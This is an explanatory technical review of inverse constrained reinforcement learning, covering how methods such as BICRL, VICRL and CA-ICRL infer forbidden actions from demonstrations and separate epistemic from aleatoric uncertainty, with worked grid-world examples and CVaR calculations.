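# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when inferring constraints from demonstrations

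## How constraints are inferred from demonstrations, and the two kinds of uncertainty

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer which actions are forbidden from the behavior of people or machines that already obey the rules. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to collect as much reward as it can by trial and error. For many tasks, the reward is easy to write down (a driving agent should reach its destination quickly), but the rules are harder to specify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the right gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Experienced drivers keep that gap without a formula, so recordings of their driving contain information about the rule. The rule is the constraint,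 the recordings are demonstrations, and the person or agent in them is the demonstrator (many papers say "expert").

Demonstrations rarely determine what the constraint is, and researchers divide the remaining uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases. They can resolve their uncertainty about the word with a dictionary, but nothing they could look up would help them predict the coin toss.

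### An avoided cell

In this example, a floor of square cells has a start on the left and a goal on the right. To keep the arithmetic simple, we allow only two routes. The shorter takes four steps and passes through a cell X, and the longer takes six steps and goes around X. Three demonstrators all take the longer route.

X may be forbidden. Or the three demonstrators may have gone around it by chance, since people do not always take the shortest way. Or X may be harmless but the cell beside it, Y, may be forbidden, and the demonstrators keep their distance from Y because the floor is slippery and they sometimes slide one cell sideways.

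*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses a model of "noisily optimal" demonstrators that lets us quantify the first two readings. The probability of a path τ is proportional to $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$, where R is the total reward and β measures how strictly the demonstrator pursues it. At β = 0 the behaviour is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect optimisation. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and β = 1. If nothing is forbidden, a demonstrator takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, and three demonstrators all do so with probability 0.0017. If X is forbidden, the detour is the only route and its probability is 1. The three detours are therefore about 590 times as likely under the constraint as under chance. With β = 0.5 the factor drops to about 51. The chance reading therefore quickly becomes less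 likely as detours accumulate, but how quickly depends on how careless we assume people are.

The slippery-floor explanation is harder to rule out. Suppose a step into X ends in Y one time in ten, and the demonstrators refuse any action that carries more than a 5% risk of landing in a forbidden cell. (Liu and colleagues report that McPherson and colleagues define forbidden actions this way for random environments.) These demonstrators also take the detour with probability 1, so observing more detours supports "X is forbidden" and "Y is forbidden and the floor is slippery" equally. The difference matters because a robot with better grip could safely walk through X if only Y is forbidden, but not if X itself is.

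### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take from a 1999 book by Altman. It has states s (here, cells), actions a (steps), and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state, which depend only on the present state and action. It also has a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) and a budget ε. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The task is to find the policy that solves

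$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon ,$$

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later steps less weight.

With a budget of zero the constraint is hard, and the agent may never take an action that has a cost. A positive budget makes the constraint soft. Suppose entering Y costs 1, there is no discounting, and the budget ε is 0.05. A policy that slides into Y in four runs out of a hundred is then acceptable because the limit applies to the average cost over runs, even though each of those four runs goes far over the budget.

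ICRL reverses this problem: the demonstrations and the reward are given, and the method has to find the cost. The assumption of a known reward matters because many combinations of reward and constraint could explain the same behaviour. An inferred constraint can also transfer to new environments better than a learned penalty added to the reward, as a small example in the survey by Liu and colleagues shows. The shortest path through a state earns 10, a path that avoids the state earns 9, and the demonstrators always take the second. A penalty of 1.5 on the state reproduces this behaviour, since it lowers the first path's reward to 8.5. In a new environment where the second path earns only 8, an agent with the learned penalty goes through the state, while an agent with the learned constraint still avoids it.

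In small grids the constraint can be a plain list of forbidden cells. For continuous states and actions, Anwar and colleagues train a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action. This is the feasibility φ(s, a), the modelled probability that the action is allowed there. The inferred cost is

$$c(s,a) = 1 - \phi(s,a).$$

Some methods use −log φ instead. The feasibility of a whole path is the product of the feasibilities of its steps, so small doubts about each step add up. A path of a hundred steps, each with a feasibility of 0.99, has a feasibility of 0.37.

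### The loop

ICRL alternates between learning a policy and correcting the constraint. In its simplest form:

1. Train a policy that maximises the known reward under the current constraint.
2. Run the policy and record its paths, the nominal trajectories.
3. Compare them with the demonstrations. Raise the feasibility of what the demonstrators did, and lower the feasibility of what only the policy did.
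4. Go back to the first step, and stop when the two sets of paths match.

On the grid, the first policy has no constraint, so its path goes straight through X. No demonstrator entered X, so the feasibility of entering it falls. The next policy's paths go around X and match the demonstrations, so the loop ends. On a larger grid, the second policy might find another shortcut that no demonstrator used, and the constraint would grow by another cell.

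Step 3 follows from the model of noisy demonstrators. The method looks for the network parameters ω under which the demonstrations are most probable. For N demonstrations τ and M nominal trajectories τ̂, Anwar and colleagues derive the update direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\omega \log \phi_\omega(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_\omega \log \phi_\omega(\hat\tau_j).$$

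The first term raises the feasibility of demonstrated paths, and the second lowers the feasibility of nominal ones. Where both kinds of path pass through the same states at the same rate, the two terms cancel. In the policy step, the same method multiplies the inferred cost by a penalty weight, which rises for as long as the policy's cost exceeds its budget. The budget is set slightly above zero because the network never outputs exactly 1, so every path has some cost and no policy could meet a budget of zero.

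Forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do would fit any set of demonstrations. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours high feasibility, so that the network fits the data with as few prohibitions as possible. Scobee and Sastry get a similar effect on grids by adding constraints one at a time, each time picking the one that rules out the most probable undemonstrated behaviour. Even so, quite different constraints can fit the same paths, and no number of demonstrations of the same kind could distinguish some of them.

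### Where chance and ignorance come in

The slippery floor is the obvious source of chance, but costs can be random too. Liu and colleagues therefore give each state and action a distribution of costs instead of a fixed number. Demonstrators also make different choices in the same situation, even when they obey the same rule. Small chances add up over a long path. If the risk of slipping is 1% at each step, about 39% of fifty-step walks contain at least one slip.

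These slips end up in the data. Scobee and Sastry point out that their method can only learn a constraint that every demonstration respects, so if one demonstrator slides into Y by accident, the method can never mark Y as forbidden. Soft constraints are one remedy, since a positive budget allows occasional violations.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats epistemic uncertainty as the result of limited data, such as too few demonstrated trajectories. Its method infers a constraint that is, at a chosen level of confidence, at least as strict as the true one. The fewer demonstrations it has, the stricter the inferred constraint must be to reach that level.

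The coverage of the demonstrations matters as much as their number. A thousand crossings between the same start and goal provide almost no information about the far corner of the floor, where the network has to extrapolate. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) therefore picks new start and goal states so that the next demonstrations pass through places where the constraint is still in doubt. The learner may also not know the dynamics. The floor throws people about at random, but the learner can find out how often this happens, and without that knowledge the avoided cell is much harder to interpret.

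Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, associate aleatoric uncertainty, from random transitions, with the policy step and epistemic uncertainty, from limited data, with the constraint step. This is a useful first approximation, but it doesn't quite fit the grid example, where the accidental slide into Y is pure chance and yet causes errors in the constraint step.

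Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the border between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model. Adding a feature to the data can turn what looked like noise into something to learn. If drivers leave a wider gap in the rain and the recordings omit the weather, the gap seems to vary at random. If the recordings include the weather, the variation becomes a rule that can be learned, though a more complicated one that takes more data to pin down. Differences between demonstrators can also look like noise. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) considers demonstrators who share constraints but pursue different objectives, and infers the shared constraints and individual preferences together. A method that assumed a single objective would have to attribute those differences to noise or to a constraint that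 does not exist.

### Splitting a prediction into two parts

To measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately, a learner needs more than one model. It therefore keeps a distribution over the network parameters ω, which is wide when many parameter values fit the data. Each set of parameters defines a model that gives a probability for an outcome Y, such as whether an action is allowed. Disagreement between the models represents epistemic uncertainty, and the uncertainty remaining in each model's prediction represents aleatoric uncertainty.

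Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the two standard ways of doing this sum. One uses entropy, $H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is 1 bit for an even yes-or-no question and 0 for a certain answer:

$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(Y\mid\omega)\big] + I(Y;\omega).$$

Total entropy equals the average entropy of the individual models plus the mutual information term I, which is how much one would expect to learn about the models by seeing the true outcome. The other uses variance:

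$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\omega)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\omega]\big).$$

Here the total uncertainty is the average variance within the models plus the variance of their means. In both equations, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part.

Two predictors, each made up of several models, can both give an action a feasibility of 0.5. In the first, every model outputs 0.5 because the action is allowed in half of all cases. In the second, half the models predict that the action is always allowed, and the other half predict that it is never allowed. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the models disagree less.

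| What the models say | Total entropy (bits) | Average within models | Mutual information | Total variance | Average within models | Variance of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half say 1, half say 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half say 0.9, half say 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The rows have identical totals and the same inferred cost of 0.5, so a learner that keeps only the average feasibility cannot distinguish them.

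The first row is a little odd for a fixed, hard constraint, because such a constraint either forbids an action or allows it, and a fully informed model would output 0 or 1. A well-calibrated 0.5 from every model requires some hidden variation, such as a gate that is closed on half the days, with recordings that do not show which days.

In practice, the learner replaces the full distribution over models with a few networks. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, say that five to ten is usual because training takes so much computation. They warn that such a small sample will miss some possibilities, which especially distorts the epistemic estimate.

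Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that when an agent must decide immediately, it may not matter whether its uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. The distinction matters once the agent can wait or ask. On the grid, a reliable answer to "may I enter X?" would permanently resolve the uncertainty in the second row, but in the first row it would give no information about tomorrow.

Depeweg and colleagues tested whether a learner does better when it chooses new data points by epistemic uncertainty alone or by total uncertainty, over 150 rounds and five repetitions. On a simulated system with state-dependent noise, the epistemic criterion reached a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18, against 0.57 for total uncertainty. On a regression problem whose noise varied with the input, the figures were −1.79 and −1.92. On a third problem the two criteria did about equally well, because total and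 epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places. These are toy problems and none of them involves a constraint, but they show that separating the two kinds of uncertainty can improve learning when the noisy regions differ from those where data are missing.

### Conditional Value-at-Risk

A limit on average cost can still allow very bad outcomes if they are rare enough. The usual alternative in this literature is to limit Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

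Suppose a route has four equally likely total costs: 0, 0, 2 and 10. The mean is 3. At α = 0.25, CVaR is the mean of the worst quarter, which is 10. At α = 0.5, it is the mean of 2 and 10, which is 6, and at α = 1, it is the ordinary mean, 3. With a budget of 4, the route meets a limit on the mean but violates one on CVaR at α = 0.25. A second route whose total cost is always 3 meets both limits.

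Xu and Liu use a formal definition that gives the same numbers by reweighting the probabilities. CVaR is the highest expected cost that can be reached by multiplying each outcome's probability by its own factor between 0 and 1/α, provided the probabilities still sum to 1. At α = 0.25 the factor can be as large as 4, which is enough to move all the probability onto the cost of 10. The definition also covers cases where the worst fraction α includes only part of an outcome's probability. At α = 0.4 the largest factor is 2.5, so 0.625 of the probability goes to the cost of 10 and the remaining 0.375 to the cost of 2, giving a CVaR of 7.

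To compute CVaR, the agent needs the distribution of future cost, not just its mean. A distributional cost critic is a network trained to predict that distribution.

The definition of CVaR does not distinguish between sources of spread in the outcomes. The four costs could be four ways of slipping on one floor, or four candidate constraints that the demonstrations leave open. The source does matter over repeated decisions, however. Suppose an agent takes an action of feasibility 0.5 ten times without feedback, at a cost of 1 for each violation. The expected number of violations is 5 under both predictors from the table. If the action is allowed at random half the time, independently on each occasion, the worst quarter of cases averages about 7 violations. If it is either always allowed or never allowed, the worst quarter averages 10, because every attempt in those cases is a violation. *Distributionally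 Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) uses CVaR with both kinds of uncertainty present. It requires the system to stay in a safe region with a chosen probability, approximates that requirement by a limit on CVaR, and penalises the learned policy only when it exceeds the limit.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about how to treat the two kinds of uncertainty, and the next four sections cover their views. The oldest approach models randomness in the demonstrators' behavior and represents missing knowledge as a posterior, a probability distribution over the constraints that might hold. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) learn such a posterior instead of a single best guess in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A second approach uses a separate component for each kind. Xu and Liu's method, UAICRL, uses a distributional cost critic for randomness and a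 mutual information term for missing knowledge. A third view is that the agent should combine both into one measure of risk, since a violation does the same harm whatever caused it. The fourth is that two categories are too few or that the standard calculations do not measure them; Wimmer and colleagues dispute the additive split. Researchers disagree about whether more demonstrations remove doubt about a constraint, whether a noisy or cautious demonstrator looks different from a constrained one, whether a distributional cost critic measures only randomness, and how an agent's caution goes wrong when it mistakes one kind of uncertainty for the other.

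## The first view: randomness belongs in the model of behaviour, doubt in a posterior

The oldest view needs no separate machinery for the two kinds of uncertainty, because Bayes' rule already keeps them apart. For a candidate constraint C and demonstrations D,

$$p(C \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid C)\, p(C).$$

The likelihood p(D | C) describes what demonstrators would do if C held, including their careless choices and their slips on the floor. The prior p(C) is the belief in C before any demonstration, and the posterior p(C | D) is the belief afterwards. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs in the likelihood, and epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the posterior. More demonstrations can narrow the posterior, but they don't reduce how often demonstrators slip or choose carelessly.

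All of this depends on a correct likelihood. If the likelihood omits a source of chance, inference attributes its effects to something else, and the posterior can concentrate on the wrong constraint.

### What five detours are worth

Suppose the shortcut through X is now worth only 1 more than the detour. By the same reasoning as for the three detours earlier, each detour multiplies the odds that X is forbidden by 1 + e^β, where β measures how strictly the demonstrator pursues reward. Five detours multiply the odds by

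$$(1+e^{\beta})^5 .$$

At β = 1 this is about 710, and at β = 0.1 it is about 41. After seeing the same five paths, a learner that starts with a 1% belief in the constraint ends up at 88% with β = 1 and 29% with β = 0.1.

The factor never falls below 32, even at β = 0, where the demonstrator chooses at random. With only two routes and no constraint, this demonstrator would take five detours in a row with probability 1/32, but the model assumes that even a random demonstrator always obeys a constraint if there is one. That is a strong assumption, because someone who pays no attention to the length of the route may not pay much attention to the rule either.

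A Bayesian who doesn't know β can infer it along with the constraint. With equal prior weight on β = 1 and β = 0.1, the five detours multiply the odds of the constraint by about 78. This is much nearer to the factor of 41 for β = 0.1 than to the 710 for β = 1, because a careless demonstrator is more likely than a careful one to take the detours if nothing is forbidden. The Bayesian is therefore less sure of the constraint than if β were known to be 1.

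### One accidental entry

The simplest likelihood for a hard constraint takes the noisy-demonstrator model and removes every path that breaks the rule:

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\;\mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ respects } C]}{Z_C}.$$

The indicator is 1 for permitted paths and 0 for all others, and Z_C is the sum of e^{βR} over the permitted paths. Forbidding something that no demonstrator did makes Z_C smaller, so every demonstration becomes more probable. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) points out that the most likely constraint set is the one with the smallest Z_C among those that permit all the demonstrations. A set that excludes even one demonstration has a likelihood of zero.

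Suppose X really is forbidden, and ninety-nine demonstrators take the detour while one enters X by accident. The true constraint then has a likelihood of exactly zero. With β = 1 and nothing forbidden, the probability of these hundred paths is about 10⁻⁵⁷, which is tiny but still greater than zero. Changing the prior doesn't help, because any prior multiplied by zero is zero.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the problem and leave a solution to future work. Without a solution, before learning starts, somebody has to pick out the demonstrations that respected the constraint. That is possible if violations leave visible damage, but otherwise it requires already knowing the constraint.

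Adding the slip to the likelihood solves the problem in this example. Suppose one detour in a hundred ends in X by accident. The hundred paths then have a probability of about 0.004 if X is forbidden and still only about 10⁻⁵⁷ if it isn't, so the data favour the true constraint by a factor of more than 10⁵⁴.

### Separating the choice from the slip

A model of whole paths has a subtler problem on a slippery floor, where a path depends partly on the demonstrator's choice and partly on luck. Suppose a demonstrator can take two steps of equal reward from a cell. The first always leads to cell A, and the second leads to B or C with equal probability. The plain maximum-entropy model spreads probability as evenly as the rewards allow, so it gives each of the three possible paths one third. It therefore predicts that demonstrators take the slippery step two times in three, although its reward is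 no higher. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the surplus "bonus entropy".

The remedy is causal entropy, which measures only the randomness of the demonstrator's choices, given what they know at each step. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the entropy of a path as the sum of this quantity and the entropy of the state transitions. Without the transition term, the two steps correctly get equal odds. Otherwise, a learner that expects the slippery step in two thirds of runs but sees it in half may infer that the step is forbidden.

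McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, built constraint inference on this idea. They compute the demonstrator's choices backwards from the end of the task:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a \text{ permitted}} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)} .$$

Q is the value of an action, averaged over where the floor may move the demonstrator next. V combines the values of the permitted actions, with most weight on the best ones. The demonstrator picks only permitted actions, and is more likely to pick those with higher values.

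An action is permitted if its risk of ending in a forbidden state x stays within a threshold ψ(x), like the 5% limit on the slippery floor:

$$p(s' = x \mid s,a) \le \psi(x).$$

A threshold of 0 allows no risk, and a threshold of 1 turns the constraint off. The test applies to the action, not to where the demonstrator ends up, so an accident no longer counts as a violation.

The algorithm sets the threshold ψ from the data. For each candidate state, it makes ψ as low as it can without excluding anything the demonstrators chose to do, while leaving every neighbouring cell at least one permitted action. Suppose each step of the detour has a 2% risk of a slide into Y, and a step into X has a 10% risk. If everyone takes the detour, the threshold for Y is 2%, and the constraint rules out X as a route. If a demonstrator then slides from the detour into Y, the threshold stays at 2%, because the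 step they chose still had only that risk.

Once the thresholds are set, the algorithm adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces e^V at the start of the task. This corresponds to choosing the smallest Z_C in the simpler model. A single backward pass evaluates all the candidates, so computation grows no faster with grid size than in the version without chance.

However, the approach can't handle deliberate violations. If one demonstrator knowingly steps into X, the threshold for Y rises to 10% and the constraint no longer rules out X. The riskiest choice in the data sets the threshold, so more demonstrations can raise it but not lower it. Accidental entries no longer reduce the likelihood to zero, but a single reckless choice still does for any threshold stricter than the risk taken.

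McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid with eight directions of movement, where one step in ten went in a random wrong direction. The first three constraints it added raised the likelihood steeply, and by the fifth it had recovered the true constraints in the area the demonstrators covered. It then wrongly added a sixth on the edge of that area, instead of one of the true constraints outside it. The test used a threshold of 0.25 for both the true constraints and the candidates, so it provides little evidence of how well the algorithm learns a demonstrator's tolerance for risk.

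### Continuous states

The backward pass needs a list of states, which a car or a walking robot doesn't have. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep causal entropy and replace the list of forbidden states with a cost function, a weighted sum of features f(s, a) with weights w. The features can come from a neural network. After each policy step, the learner compares how often the features occur in the nominal trajectories and in the demonstrations. Apart from a small budget term, the update is

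$$w \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; w + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[f]\big)\Big),$$

where η is the step size. A feature becomes more expensive if the policy produces it more often than the demonstrators do.

The effect of chance now largely cancels out. If slips send 3% of walks into Y regardless of who is walking, Y appears in 3% of both the nominal trajectories and the demonstrations, so its weight doesn't change. The learner doesn't need to know which entries were accidents, but its simulator must have the same slips as the real floor. Otherwise, the difference between the two floors will look like a preference of the demonstrators.

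In one experiment, Baert and colleagues gradually increased the probability that a grid world ignores the agent's action and moves it to a random neighbouring cell. As this probability rose, their method lost a little reward and violated the constraint slightly more often. Two methods based on plain entropy did considerably worse once the randomness was large. The theory predicts this because plain entropy is a fair approximation to causal entropy only when the environment has little randomness.

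Baert and colleagues also tested the method on recorded traffic from German highways, with a minimum distance between cars in one task and a maximum speed in the other. It outperformed the alternatives by a wide margin, which they attribute to the unpredictability of traffic. That may be right, but it can't fully explain the method's success, because the method also earned more reward with fewer violations on three simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, where causal and plain entropy should agree. Pre-training the feature network seems to matter too. On a swimming robot, the rate of violations was 0.22 without pre-training and 0.002 for the best version with it.

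### A budget for violations

Soft constraints, with their budget for occasional violations, are another option. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method by Gaurav and colleagues (2023) that learns them. Its constraint step looks for a cost function c that minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;+\; \lambda \max\!\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \epsilon\Big).$$

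The first term makes the cost of π_mix, a mixture of the learner's past policies, as high as possible. The second adds a penalty, weighted by λ, only if the demonstrators' average cost exceeds the budget ε.

With a budget of 0.05 and a cost of 1 for entering Y, three slides in a hundred demonstrations give the demonstrators an average cost of 0.03, so the second term is zero and Y keeps its full cost. With eight slides the average is 0.08, and a learner with a heavy penalty has to lower the cost of Y to about 0.6. The constraint weakens as violations accumulate, but no single violation can eliminate it.

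The drawback is that someone has to choose ε in advance. If it is too small, ordinary slips will make the learner underestimate the cost of Y. If it is too large, the learner can assign costs to things that the demonstrators freely did. The average also treats slips and deliberate violations alike, so a demonstrator can break the rule on purpose without being detected, as long as the violations stay within the budget.

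### A posterior over sets of cells

The methods so far each return a single constraint. McPherson and colleagues' algorithm could not show that the evidence for its sixth choice was much weaker than for its first. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) instead infer a probability distribution over constraints, using a method called Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL).

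A constraint here is a set of forbidden cells. A grid of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, roughly 10³⁰, which is too many to evaluate. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, BICRL samples them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the candidates that spends more time on the more probable ones. For each candidate, it computes Q and V, then multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrators' choices under the causal-entropy model. The samples give either the most probable set or an average, which gives the probability that each cell is forbidden.

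BICRL infers both the set of forbidden cells and a penalty for entering them. If that penalty is finite, a violation is improbable but not impossible. Suppose the penalty for X is 5 and β = 1. A demonstrator who takes the shortcut gains 1 and loses 5, so the probability of taking it is 0.018. Each detour now multiplies the odds of the constraint by about 3.65, and each deliberate shortcut divides them by about 41. One shortcut therefore cancels the evidence of roughly three detours, and the posterior still strongly favours the constraint after one violation in a hundred paths.

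Papadimitriou and colleagues also claim that BICRL can learn from partial trajectories and even from unconnected state-action pairs. The same likelihood explains this, because it is a product of separate choices and a missing step only removes a factor. They report that BICRL can learn from suboptimal demonstrations and in stochastic environments, and that it infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods, which leads to safer policies. A hierarchical version infers constraints in parts of a large domain and then combines them.

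The posterior is useful even when it doesn't favour one answer. On the slippery floor, a method that returns one answer has to choose between X and Y, perhaps arbitrarily. A posterior gives them equal probability, so a robot using it may ask a person about them or avoid both cells in the meantime. Papadimitriou and colleagues mention both uses, as active learning and robust policy optimisation.

Sampling is slow, though, because each new candidate requires a new set of values. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids computing a new policy at each iteration by having the user sort the demonstrations into ranked groups. The groups can differ in how badly they violate the constraint, so bad demonstrations also serve as evidence. Papadimitriou and Brown report more accurate inference than existing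 methods. But the user has to judge the demonstrations, which brings back some of the work that learning from demonstrations was meant to save.

### Beta distributions over feasibility

With continuous states there are no cells to list, and sampling sets of them stops being practical. The benchmark study by Liu and colleagues puts the distribution on the feasibility instead. In their method, Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL), a network outputs two positive numbers a and b for each state and action. These define a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

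$$\phi^{\,a-1}(1-\phi)^{\,b-1}$$

for a feasibility φ between 0 and 1. The mean is a/(a + b), and the distribution gets narrower as a + b grows.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reads a − 1 and b − 1 as counts of evidence for "allowed" and "not allowed", and defines the feasibility of a path as the fraction of people who would judge it safe. A feasibility of φ = 0.5 then means that people are evenly split on whether, say, a lane change is safe. Their disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty, because asking more people would not remove it. The width of the Beta distribution represents epistemic uncertainty about what that fraction is.

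The three distributions below all have a mean of 0.5. The mutual information is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Distribution | Evidence for / against | Mean feasibility | Mutual information (nats) | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.10 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 4 / 4 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.30 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 49 / 49 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.44 |

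Total entropy is 0.693 nats in every row. Missing knowledge accounts for over a quarter of it under Beta(1, 1) but less than 1% under Beta(50, 50). The true feasibility exceeds the 10% quantile with 90% probability. With no evidence, the feasibility could be almost anything, so it is only safe to assume a value of 0.10.

VICRL can't compute the true posterior, so it looks for the closest approximation it can represent. Its training objective favours Beta distributions that make the demonstrations probable and penalises them for moving away from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that this penalty discourages unnecessary prohibitions and regulates the distributions' width.

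The width helps little if no later step uses it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier methods, including VICRL, for using only the mean constraint, which is the same for all three rows.

### Choosing a level of confidence

The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, CA-ICRL, replaces the mean with a quantile. The user picks a confidence level ξ, such as 90%, and the method uses the feasibility

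$$\phi^*(\tau) = F^{-1}_{\text{Beta}(a,b)}(1-\xi),$$

where F⁻¹ is the quantile function of the Beta distribution for the path τ. At ξ = 0.9 this is the last column of the table. If the Beta distribution is right, the true feasibility is at least φ* with 90% probability, so a constraint built on φ* is probably at least as strict as the real one.

At a fixed confidence level, the estimate becomes less conservative with more evidence. If n pieces of evidence all favour a path, the distribution is Beta(n + 1, 1) and its 10% quantile is 0.1^{1/(n+1)}. This quantile is 0.10 with no evidence, 0.68 with five pieces, 0.90 with twenty and 0.98 with a hundred.

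To get the counts, a network compares each path with every demonstration. Each comparison yields two numbers between 0 and 1, one for "feasible" and one for "infeasible", and these add up to a and b. Training then adjusts the network so that the quantile makes the demonstrations probable. This takes a lot of computation, since the number of comparisons grows with both the number of paths from the policy and the number of demonstrations. The experiments on simulated robots took an average of 80 hours on a machine with two A100 graphics processors.

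Those experiments used five robots with random noise in their movements and two highway tasks, and the authors repeated each one 50 times. At a confidence of 70%, the rate of violations during training fell below 30% for every robot task except one, in which a cart balances a pole and higher rewards lie on the forbidden side. No method did well on that task. On a walking robot, the authors tried confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% with 150 demonstrations. Violations and reward both fell as confidence rose. With confidence at 80%, raising the number of demonstrations from 100 to 200 and 300 increased the reward, and violations eventually dropped below 20% for all three numbers of demonstrations.

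This last result supports the method's intended use. If the policy's reward is too low at the required confidence, the user can collect more demonstrations and try again. In a further test on the walker, higher reward targets required more demonstrations.

The results are weaker evidence that the stated 70% confidence is accurate. The confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is strict enough, but the experiments measure how often the policy violates the true constraint. A constraint that is slightly too lax might lead to violations in every run, or in none if the policy has no reason to go near the boundary. A violation rate below 30% is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't test the guarantee directly. The paper says there is still no way to guarantee that the policy will not violate the true constraint. It also assumes that the demonstrators never make mistakes, which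 leaves the problem of the accidental entry largely unsolved.

### Do the counts count anything?

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs and colleagues (2022) object to the general practice of training a network to output a distribution over probabilities. They argue that the network may learn the right mean without the distribution's width reflecting how much evidence there is.

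The table shows why. Suppose each path in the training data has been judged "safe" or "unsafe" only once. The probability that a Beta distribution gives to "safe" is its mean, a/(a + b), so Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both give 0.5 and get the same score whatever the judgement, which means the data can't distinguish them. Repeated judgements of the same path could, since two judges agree two thirds of the time under Beta(1, 1) and only about half the time under Beta(50, 50). Demonstrations rarely provide repeated judgements, because they record what people did and not whether the alternatives were safe.

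VICRL doesn't use that score, but it has a related difficulty. In the exact calculation, the prior counts once, while every visit to a state adds evidence. To make training easier, VICRL replaces the single divergence from the prior with a sum over the state-action pairs in the data, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey. If the same pair appears fifty times, the prior may then count fifty times too. In a simplified case with a Beta(1, 1) prior, where every visit is evidence that an action is allowed and nothing else changes, the exact posterior after fifty visits is Beta(51, 1), with a 10% quantile of 0.96. The approximation gives Beta(2, 1), with a quantile of 0.32, after either one visit or fifty, so an agent couldn't use the width of this distribution to tell when it had seen enough data.

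CA-ICRL's design partly addresses this. Each demonstration can add at most 1 to each count, so ten demonstrations can never produce Beta(50, 50), and more demonstrations tend to produce larger counts. In a test on 500 paths, half of them feasible, CA-ICRL was also better calibrated than VICRL on four of the five robots, meaning its predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely. The two were about equal on the fifth.

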